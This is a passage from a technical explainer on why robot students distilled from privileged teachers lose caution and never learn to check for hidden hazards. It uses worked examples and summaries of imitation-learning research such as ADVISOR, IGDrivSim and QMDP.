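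Randomised physics, which roboticists call domain randomisation, works in a similar way. If friction varies between episodes and the teacher does not receive its value, the teacher has to brake early enough for the slipperiest floor it might be on. Lee warns that a policy trained over a very wide range may favour actions that are safe across all of it, and so behave conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) likewise describes such policies as often "overly conservative". Many designers treat this as a defect and give the teacher the randomised values to correct it, as did an earlier project on agile walking that Mosbach and Behnke describe. Once the teacher has the friction value, it needs less margin for slipping. Even without that value, it brakes earlier only for people on its map, so it does not brake for a van with nobody behind it.

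A safety filter can account directly for uncertainty about a measurement. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a camera-only copy of a filter and subtract from the barrier an amount that grows with the uncertainty about a person's velocity. In the earlier example, if the approaching person might be walking at 0.8 metres per second instead of 0.5, a filter that allows for this would cut the robot's speed at 2 metres from 1.0 to 0.7 metres per second. The allowance changes how much room the robot gives a person who is already in the calculation, but it has no effect when the person is missing from it, because there is no velocity to be uncertain about.

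Noise does not always produce margins, even around known hazards. Cheng and colleagues trained one version of their robot on a noisy terrain map, and it stepped on edges at a rate of 0.20 per time step, compared with 0.03 for the version with exact terrain. The robot trained on the noisy map could also learn the shape of the ground by knocking its legs against it. Some of its edge contacts were probably mistakes, since a noisy map makes edges harder to avoid.

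Noise that removed hazards from the teacher's input would create doubt about whether a hazard exists. If a program deleted half of the hidden pedestrians from the teacher's map but left them in the street, then in the example with the vans, one in 199 of the vans with nobody marked behind them would still hide a person. Passing these vans at full speed would lose about 5 points per van, compared with 2 for slowing down, so the best policy would slow down at every van. Lee's list of commonly randomised conditions covers mass, friction, motor strength and delay, sensor noise and outside disturbances, but varying these in the usual way leaves every pedestrian on the map.

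## What a student learns when it cannot see the hazard

If a student's camera shows a hundred similar vans and one hides a pedestrian, the student cannot slow down only at that one, as its teacher does. *RAIL* (2026), which proposes a way to train teachers that students can copy, describes this gap as irreducible for any policy that acts only on the student's observations. The gap also arises when the missing information does not concern a hazard. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that receives a goal location the student lacks. Training still produces a policy, which depends on how the objective measures the distance between the student's actions and the teacher's.

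In a made-up example, a robot has to pick up a pan, and 5 percent of the pans are hot. Hot and cold pans look the same. The robot loses 100 points if it grasps a hot pan with its bare gripper and nothing if it grasps a cold one that way. If it puts on a heat-resistant mitt first, it loses 1 point whatever the temperature. The teacher receives the temperature and uses the mitt only for hot pans, so its average loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points.

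A robot that doesn't know the pan's temperature should use the mitt every time, because a bare grasp has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5 points and the mitt has a penalty of 1 point. This is the lowest expected penalty possible with these two actions and no further information, although a robot that could check the pan first for a small penalty might do better. Distillation does not produce this policy.

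### The student averages the teacher's actions

Suppose that both policies give a probability to each action. A common way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first. For a given observation history *h*, the average loss over all the states *s* that the student might be in is

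$$L(h) = \sum_s P(s\mid h) \sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)} .$$

Now define the teacher's action probabilities averaged over those states:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h) = \sum_s P(s\mid h)\,\pi_T(a\mid s).$$

Multiplying and dividing by this average inside the logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(h) = \underbrace{\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h)\big)}_{I(A;S\mid H=h)} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

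Only the right-hand part depends on the student, and it is zero when π_θ equals the average, so the best student chooses actions with the teacher's averaged probabilities. The other part is the mutual information between the teacher's action *A* and the hidden state *S*, given what the student has observed. It measures how much watching the teacher act would reveal about the state beyond what *h* already reveals, and no change to the student can reduce it.

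Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this result for language models whose teacher receives a worked solution, and also prove that the best student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. They trace knowledge of the problem to imitation learning papers from 2021 and 2022. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes an earlier finding that imitation averages out whatever only the teacher knows and can produce "provably poor policies".

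In the kitchen, the averaged probabilities are 95 percent for the bare grasp and 5 percent for the mitt. The student uses the mitt exactly as often as the teacher does, but at random, so it grasps 95 percent of the hot pans with a bare gripper. Its expected cost is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 1 = 4.80 .$$

Many robots run the most likely action instead of drawing one at random. This student would then always use the bare grasp, and its cost would rise to 5.00. That is almost five times the cost of always using the mitt, even though the teacher was correct about every pan and the student copied it as well as possible.

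The remaining loss is 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A student that used the mitt 99 percent of the time would have a loss of 4.38, 22 times as large, although its expected penalty would be only 1.04 points. Training pushes the student away from this careful policy because the teacher uses a bare gripper on 95 percent of the pans, and the loss counts each disagreement with the teacher without considering its consequences. If the penalty for a burn were 10,000 points instead of 100, the teacher and the student would both act exactly as before, and the student's expected penalty would be about 475 points.

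For the same reason, the remaining loss is a poor measure of danger. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), an analysis of distillation in language models, describes a case where the mutual information is positive but every action the teacher might take is equally good. For example, a robot teacher might go left or right around a table depending on a hidden but harmless fact. The student would pick a side at random and do just as well. The paper also points out that the mutual information can be zero because the teacher does the same thing in every state. A student could perfectly imitate a teacher that grasped every pan, hot or cold, with a bare gripper.

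### Squared error produces the mean action

A student that outputs a number, such as a steering angle or a gripper position, often trains on the squared difference from the teacher's number. Let *m*(*h*) be the teacher's action averaged over the states that fit *h*. Then

$$\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,\lVert \pi_\theta(h)-\pi_T(s)\rVert^2 = \lVert \pi_\theta(h)-m(h)\rVert^2 + \sum_s P(s\mid h)\,\lVert \pi_T(s)-m(h)\rVert^2 .$$

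The best student outputs *m*(*h*), and its remaining loss is the variance of the teacher's action. A student that outputs a Gaussian of fixed width and is trained with forward KL learns the same mean, because forward KL then differs from squared error only by a constant and a scale factor.

The mean of two good actions can be a bad one. Suppose that a crate blocks the middle of a corridor and extends to either the left wall or the right wall, with equal chance. The student's camera shows only the middle of the crate. The teacher steers +1, to the right, when the left side is blocked, and −1 when the right side is. If the student steers *u*, its average loss is

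$$\tfrac12 (u-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (u+1)^2 = u^2 + 1 ,$$

which is smallest at *u* = 0. The student drives straight into the crate every time. A student that always steered right would have a loss of 2 instead of 1 and would hit the crate half the time, so in this corridor the training objective prefers the policy with twice as many collisions.

Policies that can represent several separate peaks of probability avoid this failure. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise step by step, are one example. Such a student would steer left half the time and right half the time, as under forward KL, but it would be guessing, so it would still hit the crate in half the trials. Stopping would be safe, but the teacher never stops here, so the student has no example of it.

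The objective in the first section used plain distance rather than squared distance, so when the student outputs a single number, its best output is the median of the teacher's actions. In the corridor, every steering value from −1 to +1 has the same average distance of 1, so driving into the crate scores the same as choosing a side. If the teacher grips a cold pan by the rim and a hot one by the handle, 30 centimetres away, a student trained with squared error grips 1.5 centimetres from the usual grasp point on the rim. A student trained with plain distance grips exactly at that point, and neither student reaches the handle when the pan is hot.

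### Reverse KL makes the student commit

Some distillation methods put the student first in the divergence, which is called reverse KL. This penalises the student heavily for an action that the teacher would almost never take. It might seem to protect against the burn, since the teacher almost never touches a hot pan. But the penalty counts only in proportion to how likely each state is. Minimising

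$$\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

gives a normalised geometric mean of the teacher's distributions:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h) \;\propto\; \prod_s \pi_T(a\mid s)^{P(s\mid h)} .$$

*Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) proves this formula for robots that combine their separate estimates of where a target is. The behaviour is useful there because the combined estimate keeps only the locations that all the robots consider possible.

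A teacher that never errs breaks the formula. The bare grasp has probability zero when the pan is hot and the mitt has probability zero when it is cold, so every student has an infinite loss. Suppose instead that the teacher takes the wrong action 1 percent of the time. The odds of the bare grasp against the mitt are then

$$\frac{0.99^{0.95}\times 0.01^{0.05}}{0.01^{0.95}\times 0.99^{0.05}} = 99^{0.9} \approx 62.5 .$$

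The reverse KL student grasps with a bare gripper about 98 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 4.94. A student trained with forward KL on the same imperfect teacher does so 94 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 4.76. A more reliable teacher makes the reverse KL student worse. If the teacher errs once in a thousand grasps, the student uses a bare gripper 99.8 percent of the time. Changing the divergence therefore does not recover the caution, and in this kitchen reverse KL removes some of the little caution that averaging left.

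### A weak cue helps a little

Suppose that 40 percent of the hot pans give off visible steam, and that 2 percent of the cold ones appear to, perhaps because of a kettle behind them. By Bayes' rule, a pan with steam has a 51 percent chance of being hot, and a pan without steam has a 3.1 percent chance. The student can then act differently in the two cases, and the remaining forward KL loss falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

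| Policy | Expected cost when all pans look alike | Expected cost with the steam cue |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher that knows the temperature | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Student trained with forward KL | 4.80 | 3.93 |
| The same student, taking only its likeliest action | 5.00 | 3.04 |
| Student trained with reverse KL, teacher errs 1 percent of the time | 4.94 | 3.93 |
| Mitt every time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The student that takes its most likely action now uses the mitt whenever it detects steam. All its remaining risk comes from grasping the 60 percent of hot pans that give off no steam without the mitt. The best policy is still to always use the mitt, because even when there is no steam, a 3.1 percent chance of losing 100 points is worse than a certain loss of 1. Leaving the mitt off would be reasonable only if the chance that a pan without steam is hot fell below 1 percent. If the false alarm rate stayed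 at 2 percent, at least 81 percent of hot pans would have to give off steam for that to happen.

The likeliest-action student, by contrast, leaves the mitt off whenever the chance of heat is below 50 percent. Under these penalties, a policy should use the mitt whenever that chance is above 1 percent, so between 1 and 50 percent the student's imitation leads it to the unsafe choice.

### A theorem on when distillation fails and when it works

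Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that this failure can occur even when observations carry information about the state. They use a number γ between 0 and 1 for how informative the observations are. At γ = 1 an observation identifies the state, and at lower values different states can produce the same observation. For every γ below 1, and every ε between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which the distilled student falls short of the best possible student by at least

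$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

where the largest possible reward is 1. The shortfall remains with unlimited data, whichever policy collects it.

The example has two states, two observations, two actions and a single decision. State 1 always produces observation 1. State 2 produces observation 1 with probability 1 − γ and observation 2 otherwise. The starting probabilities make the two states equally likely after observation 1. Action 1 is right in state 1 and earns 1 point, while action 2 is right in state 2 and earns only ε. The wrong action earns nothing in either state. The teacher always takes the right action. After observation 1, the student copies both actions equally often and earns (1 + ε)/4 on average, whereas always taking action 1 would earn 1/2.

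With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the best student averages 0.46 points over both observations and the distilled student averages 0.26. As in the kitchen, the distilled student loses points because imitation gives matching the teacher the same weight whether it earns 0.1 points or 1.

The proposition proves that such problems exist but does not estimate how common they are. Cai and colleagues state it for a broad family of divergences that includes both directions of KL, but their proof does not work for reverse KL. Their teacher never errs, so every student has an infinite reverse KL loss after observation 1.

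Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which distillation does work, the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the starting state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together must determine the current state. A student can then track the state through an episode. Cai and colleagues prove that a student can learn the rule for decoding the state from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the probability of any decoding error during an episode is at most ε, the student earns on average at most *H*ε less than its teacher, where *H* is the number of steps and each step earns at most 1 point. For example, a 1 percent chance of any error during a 100-step episode lowers the student's average score by at most 1 point out of a possible 100.

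Several kinds of problem satisfy the condition. In one, each observation can come from only one state. In another, the last few observations and actions always identify the state. A third has a fixed starting state and no randomness in how the state changes, so the student can work out the state from its own actions even if its camera shows nothing useful.

The condition holds when a person walks behind a shelf with no other exit, because the student can infer from its history that the person is still there. It fails if there is a door behind the shelf, because the person may have left. It also fails for the pan at the first image, because a hot pan and a cold one look the same in it.

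The condition is stricter than imitation requires, because a student only has to determine the teacher's action, which may be the same in many states. If the teacher uses the mitt at both 90 °C and 180 °C, the student doesn't need to tell those temperatures apart.

Many real tasks lie between the two extremes, because the student's history nearly determines the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning without privileged information, in theory and on simulated walking robots. The result depended on how random the changes in the hidden state were. That randomness prevents a student from tracking the state through its own history.

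### More data, larger networks, DAgger and memory

More training data would only bring the student closer to using the mitt exactly 5 percent of the time, because it would improve the student's estimate of how often pans are hot. With limited data, the training loss can be misleading. A large network might memorise the scratches on each pan in the training set and so learn which ones were hot. Its training loss would then fall below 0.20, but the scratches would not help it identify hot pans in a new kitchen.

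A larger network does help with other parts of the gap. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Self-Distillation*, trained a robot policy with a teacher that received later camera frames from a recorded demonstration, while the student received only the current ones. They prove that the forward KL loss is the sum of three amounts:

- the information about the teacher's action that only the later frames contain
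- the information that the student loses when it compresses its own images into a short summary
- the error in the student's approximation of the best policy for that summary

A larger student can reduce the compression loss and the approximation error. The information in the later frames stays out of its reach.

The student that He and colleagues trained still succeeded in 98.5 percent of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Missing information does not always cause failure, because the current images may be enough to choose an action that works. The student also trained on the demonstrated actions, so this result does not show how much copying the teacher contributed.

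Hossain and colleagues measured how much a written solution helps language models of different sizes finish mathematics problems. They cut off each model's failed attempts and let it continue with or without the solution. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer in 77 percent of continuations with the solution and 37 percent without it, a gap of 40 points. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67 and 50 percent, a gap of 17 points. A better model can work out the answer from the problem alone. There is no reason to expect the gap to shrink in the same way when a robot must judge a pan's temperature from a picture, because the picture does not determine the temperature.

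DAgger does not solve this problem either, because it leaves the student's input unchanged. *PTLD* (2026), a project on robot hands, uses a version of DAgger to make the student more robust. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) treats that robustness as separate from the problem of identical observations that require different actions.

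DAgger makes the gap between teacher and student easier to measure. Suppose a student with memory trains by behaviour cloning on recordings of the teacher's driving. The teacher starts to brake 20 metres before a van that hides a pedestrian. Once that braking is in the student's history, the student can predict the rest of the manoeuvre from it, so the loss on the recordings is low. On the road, the student chooses its own actions, so nothing prompts it to start braking and it drives past the van at full speed. With DAgger, the student drives during training, so the teacher's braking is no longer in the history and the loss reflects what the student can infer without it.

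Longer memory helps only if the history contains evidence of the hazard. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* combines memory with a plan computed from the initial scene, which helps when the robot's hand later blocks its view of the objects.

Researchers can also make the hazard more common in training. The student still can't tell whether a particular pan is hot, but the average of the teacher's actions shifts toward using the mitt. If half the training pans are hot, the forward KL student uses the mitt half the time, and its cost in the original kitchen falls from 4.80 to 3.00. If 90 percent are hot, the cost falls to 1.40. A student that takes its most likely action uses the mitt every time once more than half the training pans are hot. This can work, but the researcher has to choose a share of hot pans that suits the cost of a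 burn, because the objective doesn't include that cost. The same adjustment would make a car slow down at every van, whether or not pedestrians are common there.

### Why a small imitation loss can guarantee safety elsewhere

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers trained teams of robots to cross a shared space without collisions. During training, a central safety filter used the positions and proposed actions of the whole team to correct unsafe commands. The researchers trained each robot's policy to reproduce the filter's output, including in artificially generated near-collisions, and then removed the filter. They prove that a small distillation loss limits how far a robot can cross its safety margin.

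The proof goes from the loss to the safety margin in steps. Let *e* be the distance between the policy's command and the filter's. Let ν be the amount by which the policy violates the filter's condition, which for robots that set their speed directly is how much too fast they approach an obstacle. If the filter's own command is safe, then

$$\nu \le \lVert a\rVert\, e ,$$

where the constant ‖*a*‖ is 1 for an obstacle and √2 for a pair of robots. Let *b* be the barrier, the function that is positive inside the safe region, and α the rate constant in the filter's condition. A robot that starts in the safe region and never exceeds a violation of ν̄ satisfies

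$$b \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at every later moment, so small errors do not add up over time. The filter in the experiments had α = 3 per second and kept a margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles. A robot that always approached 0.15 metres per second too fast would cross at most 5 centimetres of that margin.

The experiments support this chain of reasoning. Policies that received only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes. A standard reinforcement learning policy trained with the filter but without distillation collided in 98 percent of episodes once the filter was removed. Across 21 policies for robots that set their speed directly, lower distillation loss was associated with fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86). The guarantee of a low collision probability also requires the training states to cover those the robots later reach. A policy trained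 with three robots collided in 7 percent of episodes when tested with 16.

The bound remains true for a student that lacks hazard information, but the student's loss cannot reach zero. The filter from the previous section keeps a robot half a metre from people. Suppose a curtain hides a person half a metre ahead in one case out of 20. The filter's command is 0 when the person is there and 1.2 metres per second when nobody is. The student that minimises squared error drives at 1.14 metres per second in both cases, and its average squared error cannot fall below 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.2² = 0.068.

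That number looks small because the hazard is rare. When the person is there, the robot exceeds the filter's limit by the full 1.14 metres per second. With this filter's α of 1 per second and its half-metre margin, the theorem rules out a collision only for violations below 0.5 metres per second. The probability version of the bound allows collisions in up to 26 percent of moments like this one, and a person is present in only 5 percent, so it doesn't rule out a collision every time the hidden person is there.

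Gadipudi and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for their own system. The filter's command for one robot depends on what a neighbouring robot intends to do, which a robot with only local observations cannot know. The expected squared error in matching that command, given what the robot observes, is therefore at least a quarter of the variance of the neighbour's intended speed along the line between the two robots. The robots can still avoid collisions without matching the filter exactly. Each can take responsibility for half of the required slowing, which it can calculate from its own observations. If every robot does this, no pair collides.

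This solution depends on each robot sensing its neighbour's position. The robots that set their speed directly sense everything within 2.5 metres and move at up to 2 metres per second along each axis. At that range, even a robot driving at full speed towards an unseen neighbour satisfies its half of the condition, so it detects the neighbour before the neighbour is close enough to matter. By contrast, the pan and the person behind the curtain are already within reach while the student has no evidence of them. A car passing a parked van could get similar protection by driving slowly enough to stop for anybody who stepped out, but the teacher's label at an empty van is full speed.

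## Checking and slowing down, which an informed teacher never needs to show

The distilled student in the kitchen uses the mitt on too few pans, but it does use it sometimes, because the teacher puts it on for hot pans. Other careful actions never appear in the training data. A robot that doesn't know a pan's temperature could touch the pan with a contact thermometer before grasping it, but a teacher that receives the temperature has no reason to do this.

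Suppose that the test costs 0.2 points for the delay and always gives the right answer. The robot then grasps cold pans with a bare gripper and uses the mitt for the 5 percent that are hot, so its expected cost is

$$0.2 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25 ,$$

compared with 1.00 for using the mitt every time. The test would be worth using at any price below 0.95 points. It doesn't have to be perfect either. At a price of 0.2, testing still beats always using the mitt as long as the thermometer misses fewer than about 15 percent of hot pans.

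Copying cannot teach the student to test a pan with the thermometer. The best student under forward KL takes each action as often as the teacher does on average, so it uses the mitt 5 percent of the time and never tests. Heating more of the training pans makes the student use the mitt more often but does not make it test. DAgger does not help, because the teacher's label for an untested pan is always a bare grasp or the mitt. If the student happened to touch a pan with the thermometer during training, the labels that followed would teach it how to act on the reading, but it would still not learn to perform the test.

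The training data also include some braking at blind corners, because the teacher brakes when somebody is behind the wall. But a robot with only a camera needs to slow down, look, and speed up again if the corridor is clear. The teacher never does this, because it knows whether the corridor is empty before it gets there.

### The Lighthouse example

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells numbered from −*N* to *N*. It can see only *i* cells in each direction. The goal is at either end with equal probability, and the agent has to reach it in as few steps as possible.

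The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it in *N* steps. The best student picks a side and walks until it can see that end. If the goal is there, the student carries on, and if not, it turns round and walks to the other end. This takes 2*N* − *i* steps on average. The first part of the walk is a check to find out which end has the goal.

Until a student trained to imitate the teacher has seen an end of the row, its observations fit both goal positions equally well. The teacher's label is "left" in half of these cases and "right" in the other half, so the student learns to choose a direction at random at every step. This random walk takes (*N* − *i*)² steps on average to come within *i* cells of an end, where the student can see it. The student then goes directly to the goal, which takes another *N* steps on average.

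| Row | Teacher | Best student | Imitating student |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 4, sees 1 cell | 4 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
| *N* = 10, sees 1 cell | 10 steps | 19 steps | 91 steps |

The analysis assumes that the training data cover every position and every history. A student with memory that was trained only on the teacher's own walks would choose a side at random on its first step and keep going, because the teacher never turns round. Half the time it would reach the empty end, and the data contain no example of what to do there.

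*PAST* (2026), a paper on language models, gives a starker case. A student writes a string of *T* binary digits and succeeds if they are all the same. The teacher receives the last digit of the student's finished string and labels every position with that digit, so a teacher writing its own string always succeeds. If the student starts by writing random digits, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far, so it learns nothing from the labels. With ten digits, it succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. Yet it could succeed every time by repeating its own first digit, which requires no hidden information.

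Weihs and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional version of the Lighthouse with trained networks. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, used behaviour cloning to train 25 students for each combination, and tested each student on 200 episodes. Students were close to optimal when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much slower when it saw even a little further. The widest gaps in vision did not always produce the worst students.

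### Shifting weight from imitation to reward

The remedy that Weihs and colleagues propose, ADVISOR, uses imitation where the student can reproduce the teacher's action and reinforcement learning where it cannot. It works in four steps:

1. The student's network gets a second output, called the auxiliary policy, which trains only by imitation. It receives the same observations as the student, so it learns the teacher's averaged probabilities.
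2. In each state, the program computes the KL divergence *d* between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the auxiliary policy.
3. The program converts this distance into a weight, *w* = e^(−α*d*), where α is a positive constant that the researcher chooses.
4. The student trains on *w* times the imitation loss plus (1 − *w*) times a loss based on reward.

If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the weight simplifies to *p*^α, where *p* is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action. In the Lighthouse, *p* is one half until the student sees an end. With α = 8, the weight is then 1/256, so the student trains almost entirely on reward, which favours walking to one end to look. Once it sees an end, it can predict the teacher's action, the weight rises to 1, and it learns the rest of the route by imitation.

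The weight is less suitable for rare hazards. In the kitchen, the auxiliary policy gives the bare grasp a probability of 0.95, so with α = 8 the weight on imitation is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 for a cold pan and almost zero for a hot one. If the reward loss is the expected number of points lost, and the student tries the thermometer during training, the combined objective is lowest when the student tests 87 percent of pans and grasps the rest with a bare gripper. With α = 32, it tests 96 percent.

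| Policy in the kitchen | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Teacher that knows the temperature | 0.05 |
| Test every pan, then act on the result | 0.25 |
| Weighted imitation and reward, α = 32 | 0.43 |
| Weighted imitation and reward, α = 8 | 0.86 |
| Mitt every time | 1.00 |
| Student trained with forward KL | 4.80 |

The weighted student still burns itself because the weight measures how well the student can predict the teacher, not how much harm a wrong prediction does. Weihs and colleagues note that their distance can differ between two states that look identical to the student. They suggest averaging the distance over all such states, or taking the largest, but leave this to future work. In the kitchen, taking the largest distance would reduce the weight to almost zero for every pan, and the student would learn to test nearly all of them.

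Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. The task that best isolates checking takes place on a dark 15-by-15 grid crossed by seven rivers of lava. Touching lava ends the episode. The agent's observations are blank until it turns on a light, which then stays on. The teacher takes the shortest safe path whether the light is on or off, so its labels never include turning on the light. ADVISOR methods scored 0.8 out of 1 on this task, and every other kind of method scored 0, including reinforcement learning alone and fixed mixtures of imitation and reward.

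Another task, Poisoned Doors, has a safe option that an informed teacher never uses. One door gives 1 point but needs a ten-digit code that is the same in every episode. Of the three other doors, one gives 2 points and two subtract 2 points, and their positions change each episode. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. A student that copies the teacher opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning scored 0 because it never found the code, and ADVISOR scored 1. ADVISOR probably succeeded because reward training steered the student to the locked door and imitation then taught it the code, which it could copy since the code never changed.

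Some of these tasks were designed to expose the imitation gap, so the results in realistic simulated homes are a harder test. When the robot had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2 percent of trials, compared with 79.0 percent for reinforcement learning alone and 76.7 percent for imitation alone. When the robot had to search for a type of object, the teacher took the shortest path to the object and so never searched. In that task, ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning alone, but its final success rate was 29.9 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for reinforcement learning alone and 13.6 percent for imitation alone.

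Some of ADVISOR's gains may be unrelated to missing information. In the two-dimensional Lighthouse, when the teacher and student could both see five cells, ADVISOR came close to optimal in all 25 runs, while behaviour cloning did so in only 52 percent. Weihs and colleagues suspect that the reward makes the student explore more and reach states that are easier to imitate.

### A maze and a driving simulator

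*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a car that learns to drive in fog by copying a driver recorded in clear weather. The recorded driver sees far ahead and keeps up speed. A car should slow down in fog, but the recordings contain no example of this.

The first test used a 13-by-13 maze. The expert always knew where the goal was, but the learner saw it only when it was inside a small area of size 3 around the learner. The learner should have explored the maze until the goal came into view. When it copied the fully informed expert, it never learned to explore, and its score stayed below the best possible for its limited view. In a control experiment, the learner copied an expert with the same limited view and quickly reached the best possible score. The learner could therefore represent and learn exploration, and it failed only when the demonstrations didn't include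 it.

The main experiments used recordings of human drivers in the driving simulator Waymax. Grislain and colleagues limited the learner's view, for example to a 4-metre cone in front of the car, and trained it on 152,808 scenes. They compared imitation alone with imitation plus a small penalty for every moment the car overlapped another vehicle or left the road. With the narrow cone, the penalty reduced the share of steps spent overlapping other vehicles from 5.73 to 3.70 percent and the share spent off the road from 2.39 to 1.10 percent. The penalised policy also moved further from the human drivers' routes, which suggests it learned something the drivers did not demonstrate.

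But the share of scenes with at least one collision hardly changed, from 25.2 to 24.7 percent. Grislain and colleagues report that the penalised cars braked hard when something entered their view, while the human drivers anticipated it and braked smoothly. The hard braking is a faster reaction to a visible hazard, not a precaution against a hidden one. The penalty also reduced collisions for the learner that received the full recorded scene, from 22.2 to 21.2 percent of scenes. Grislain and colleagues argue that even this learner lacks some of what a human driver perceives, such as sounds. The penalty may instead correct ordinary copying errors, so the driving results are weaker evidence about missing checks than the maze results.

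### Deciding what a check is worth

ADVISOR and the driving experiments need a reward or penalty during training. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study the case where the learner has a simulator and demonstrations but no reward. They use a variant of a problem from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100, and listening at the doors loses 1. The expert never listens because it knows where the tiger is.

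If listening always reveals the tiger, a student that imitates the expert opens a door at random and earns −45γ on average, while a student that listens first earns 10γ − 1. Here γ is a discount factor just below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.95, the two students earn about −43 and 8.5 points. If listening is right only 85 percent of the time, opening a door after one sound still loses 6.5 points on average, before discounting. After two sounds that agree, the student is 97 percent sure and gains about 6.7 points on average by opening a door. A useful check may therefore require several actions, with the number depending on the results.

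The method of Vuorio and colleagues first infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, given that the expert knew the hidden fact. A designer must then list the states in which the agent may safely gather information and specify a probability distribution for the reward there. Finally, the program computes the policy with the highest average reward, given uncertainty about the hidden fact.

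Vuorio and colleagues argue that this additional input is unavoidable because the demonstrations don't show which checks are safe or what their drawbacks are. In their experiments, the agent rarely listened when the designer gave listening a low value. As the value rose, the agent listened longer and found the gold more often, but when listening was worth as much as the gold, it never stopped. In a larger maze, the method did about as well with a suitable value as with a handmade reward. Without the additional input, the agent began by choosing a door at random.

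For the kitchen, a designer would have to specify that touching a pan with the thermometer is safe and carries a penalty of about 0.2 points. If the penalty were above 0.95, the student would use the mitt every time. The experiments are small, and they assume that the list of safe checks is known and that the agent can compute exact probabilities for the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

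### The QMDP approximation

Planning researchers studied a related failure long before robots were distilled from teachers. Calculating the best policy under uncertainty is usually intractable, so Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, studied approximations, including one called QMDP. It first solves the problem as if the state were fully known. This gives a value Q(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting perfectly. The robot then chooses

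$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid h)\, Q(s,a) .$$

The formula treats the robot as uncertain now but fully informed from the next step on. It therefore assigns no value to the information a check provides, since it assumes the robot will have that information anyway.

In the Lighthouse, QMDP gives "left" and "right" the same value at every position until an end comes into view, because either move takes the agent one step closer to one possible goal and one step farther from the other. If the agent breaks these ties at random, it behaves like the imitating student.

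In the kitchen, QMDP does much better than imitation. Without a thermometer, it always uses the mitt, because Q includes the penalty for a burn and so gives the bare grasp a value of −5 and the mitt −1. With a thermometer, it gives the test a value of −0.25 and tests the pan. But it would give standing still the same value if that also lost 0.2 points. If standing still lost only 0.1, the robot would stand there forever, because QMDP assumes that the temperature will be known at the next step.

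*Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) trains a policy to copy an oracle that knows the whole map. The paper shows that this is equivalent to guessing a map that fits the observations so far and doing what the oracle would do there. If a student instead copies the oracle's values for each action, the average it learns is the sum in the QMDP formula. These values reflect how bad a mistake would be, but not the benefit of checking first.

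*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get a higher return than any policy without that information. The kitchen teacher is impossibly good because its cost is 0.05, while the best student with a thermometer has a cost of 0.25. The paper gives conditions that an expert must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. When an expert does not meet them, the paper's method also uses rewards from the environment. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues) likewise trains a learner to balance similarity to a fully informed expert against its own return.

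### Which kinds of caution are missing

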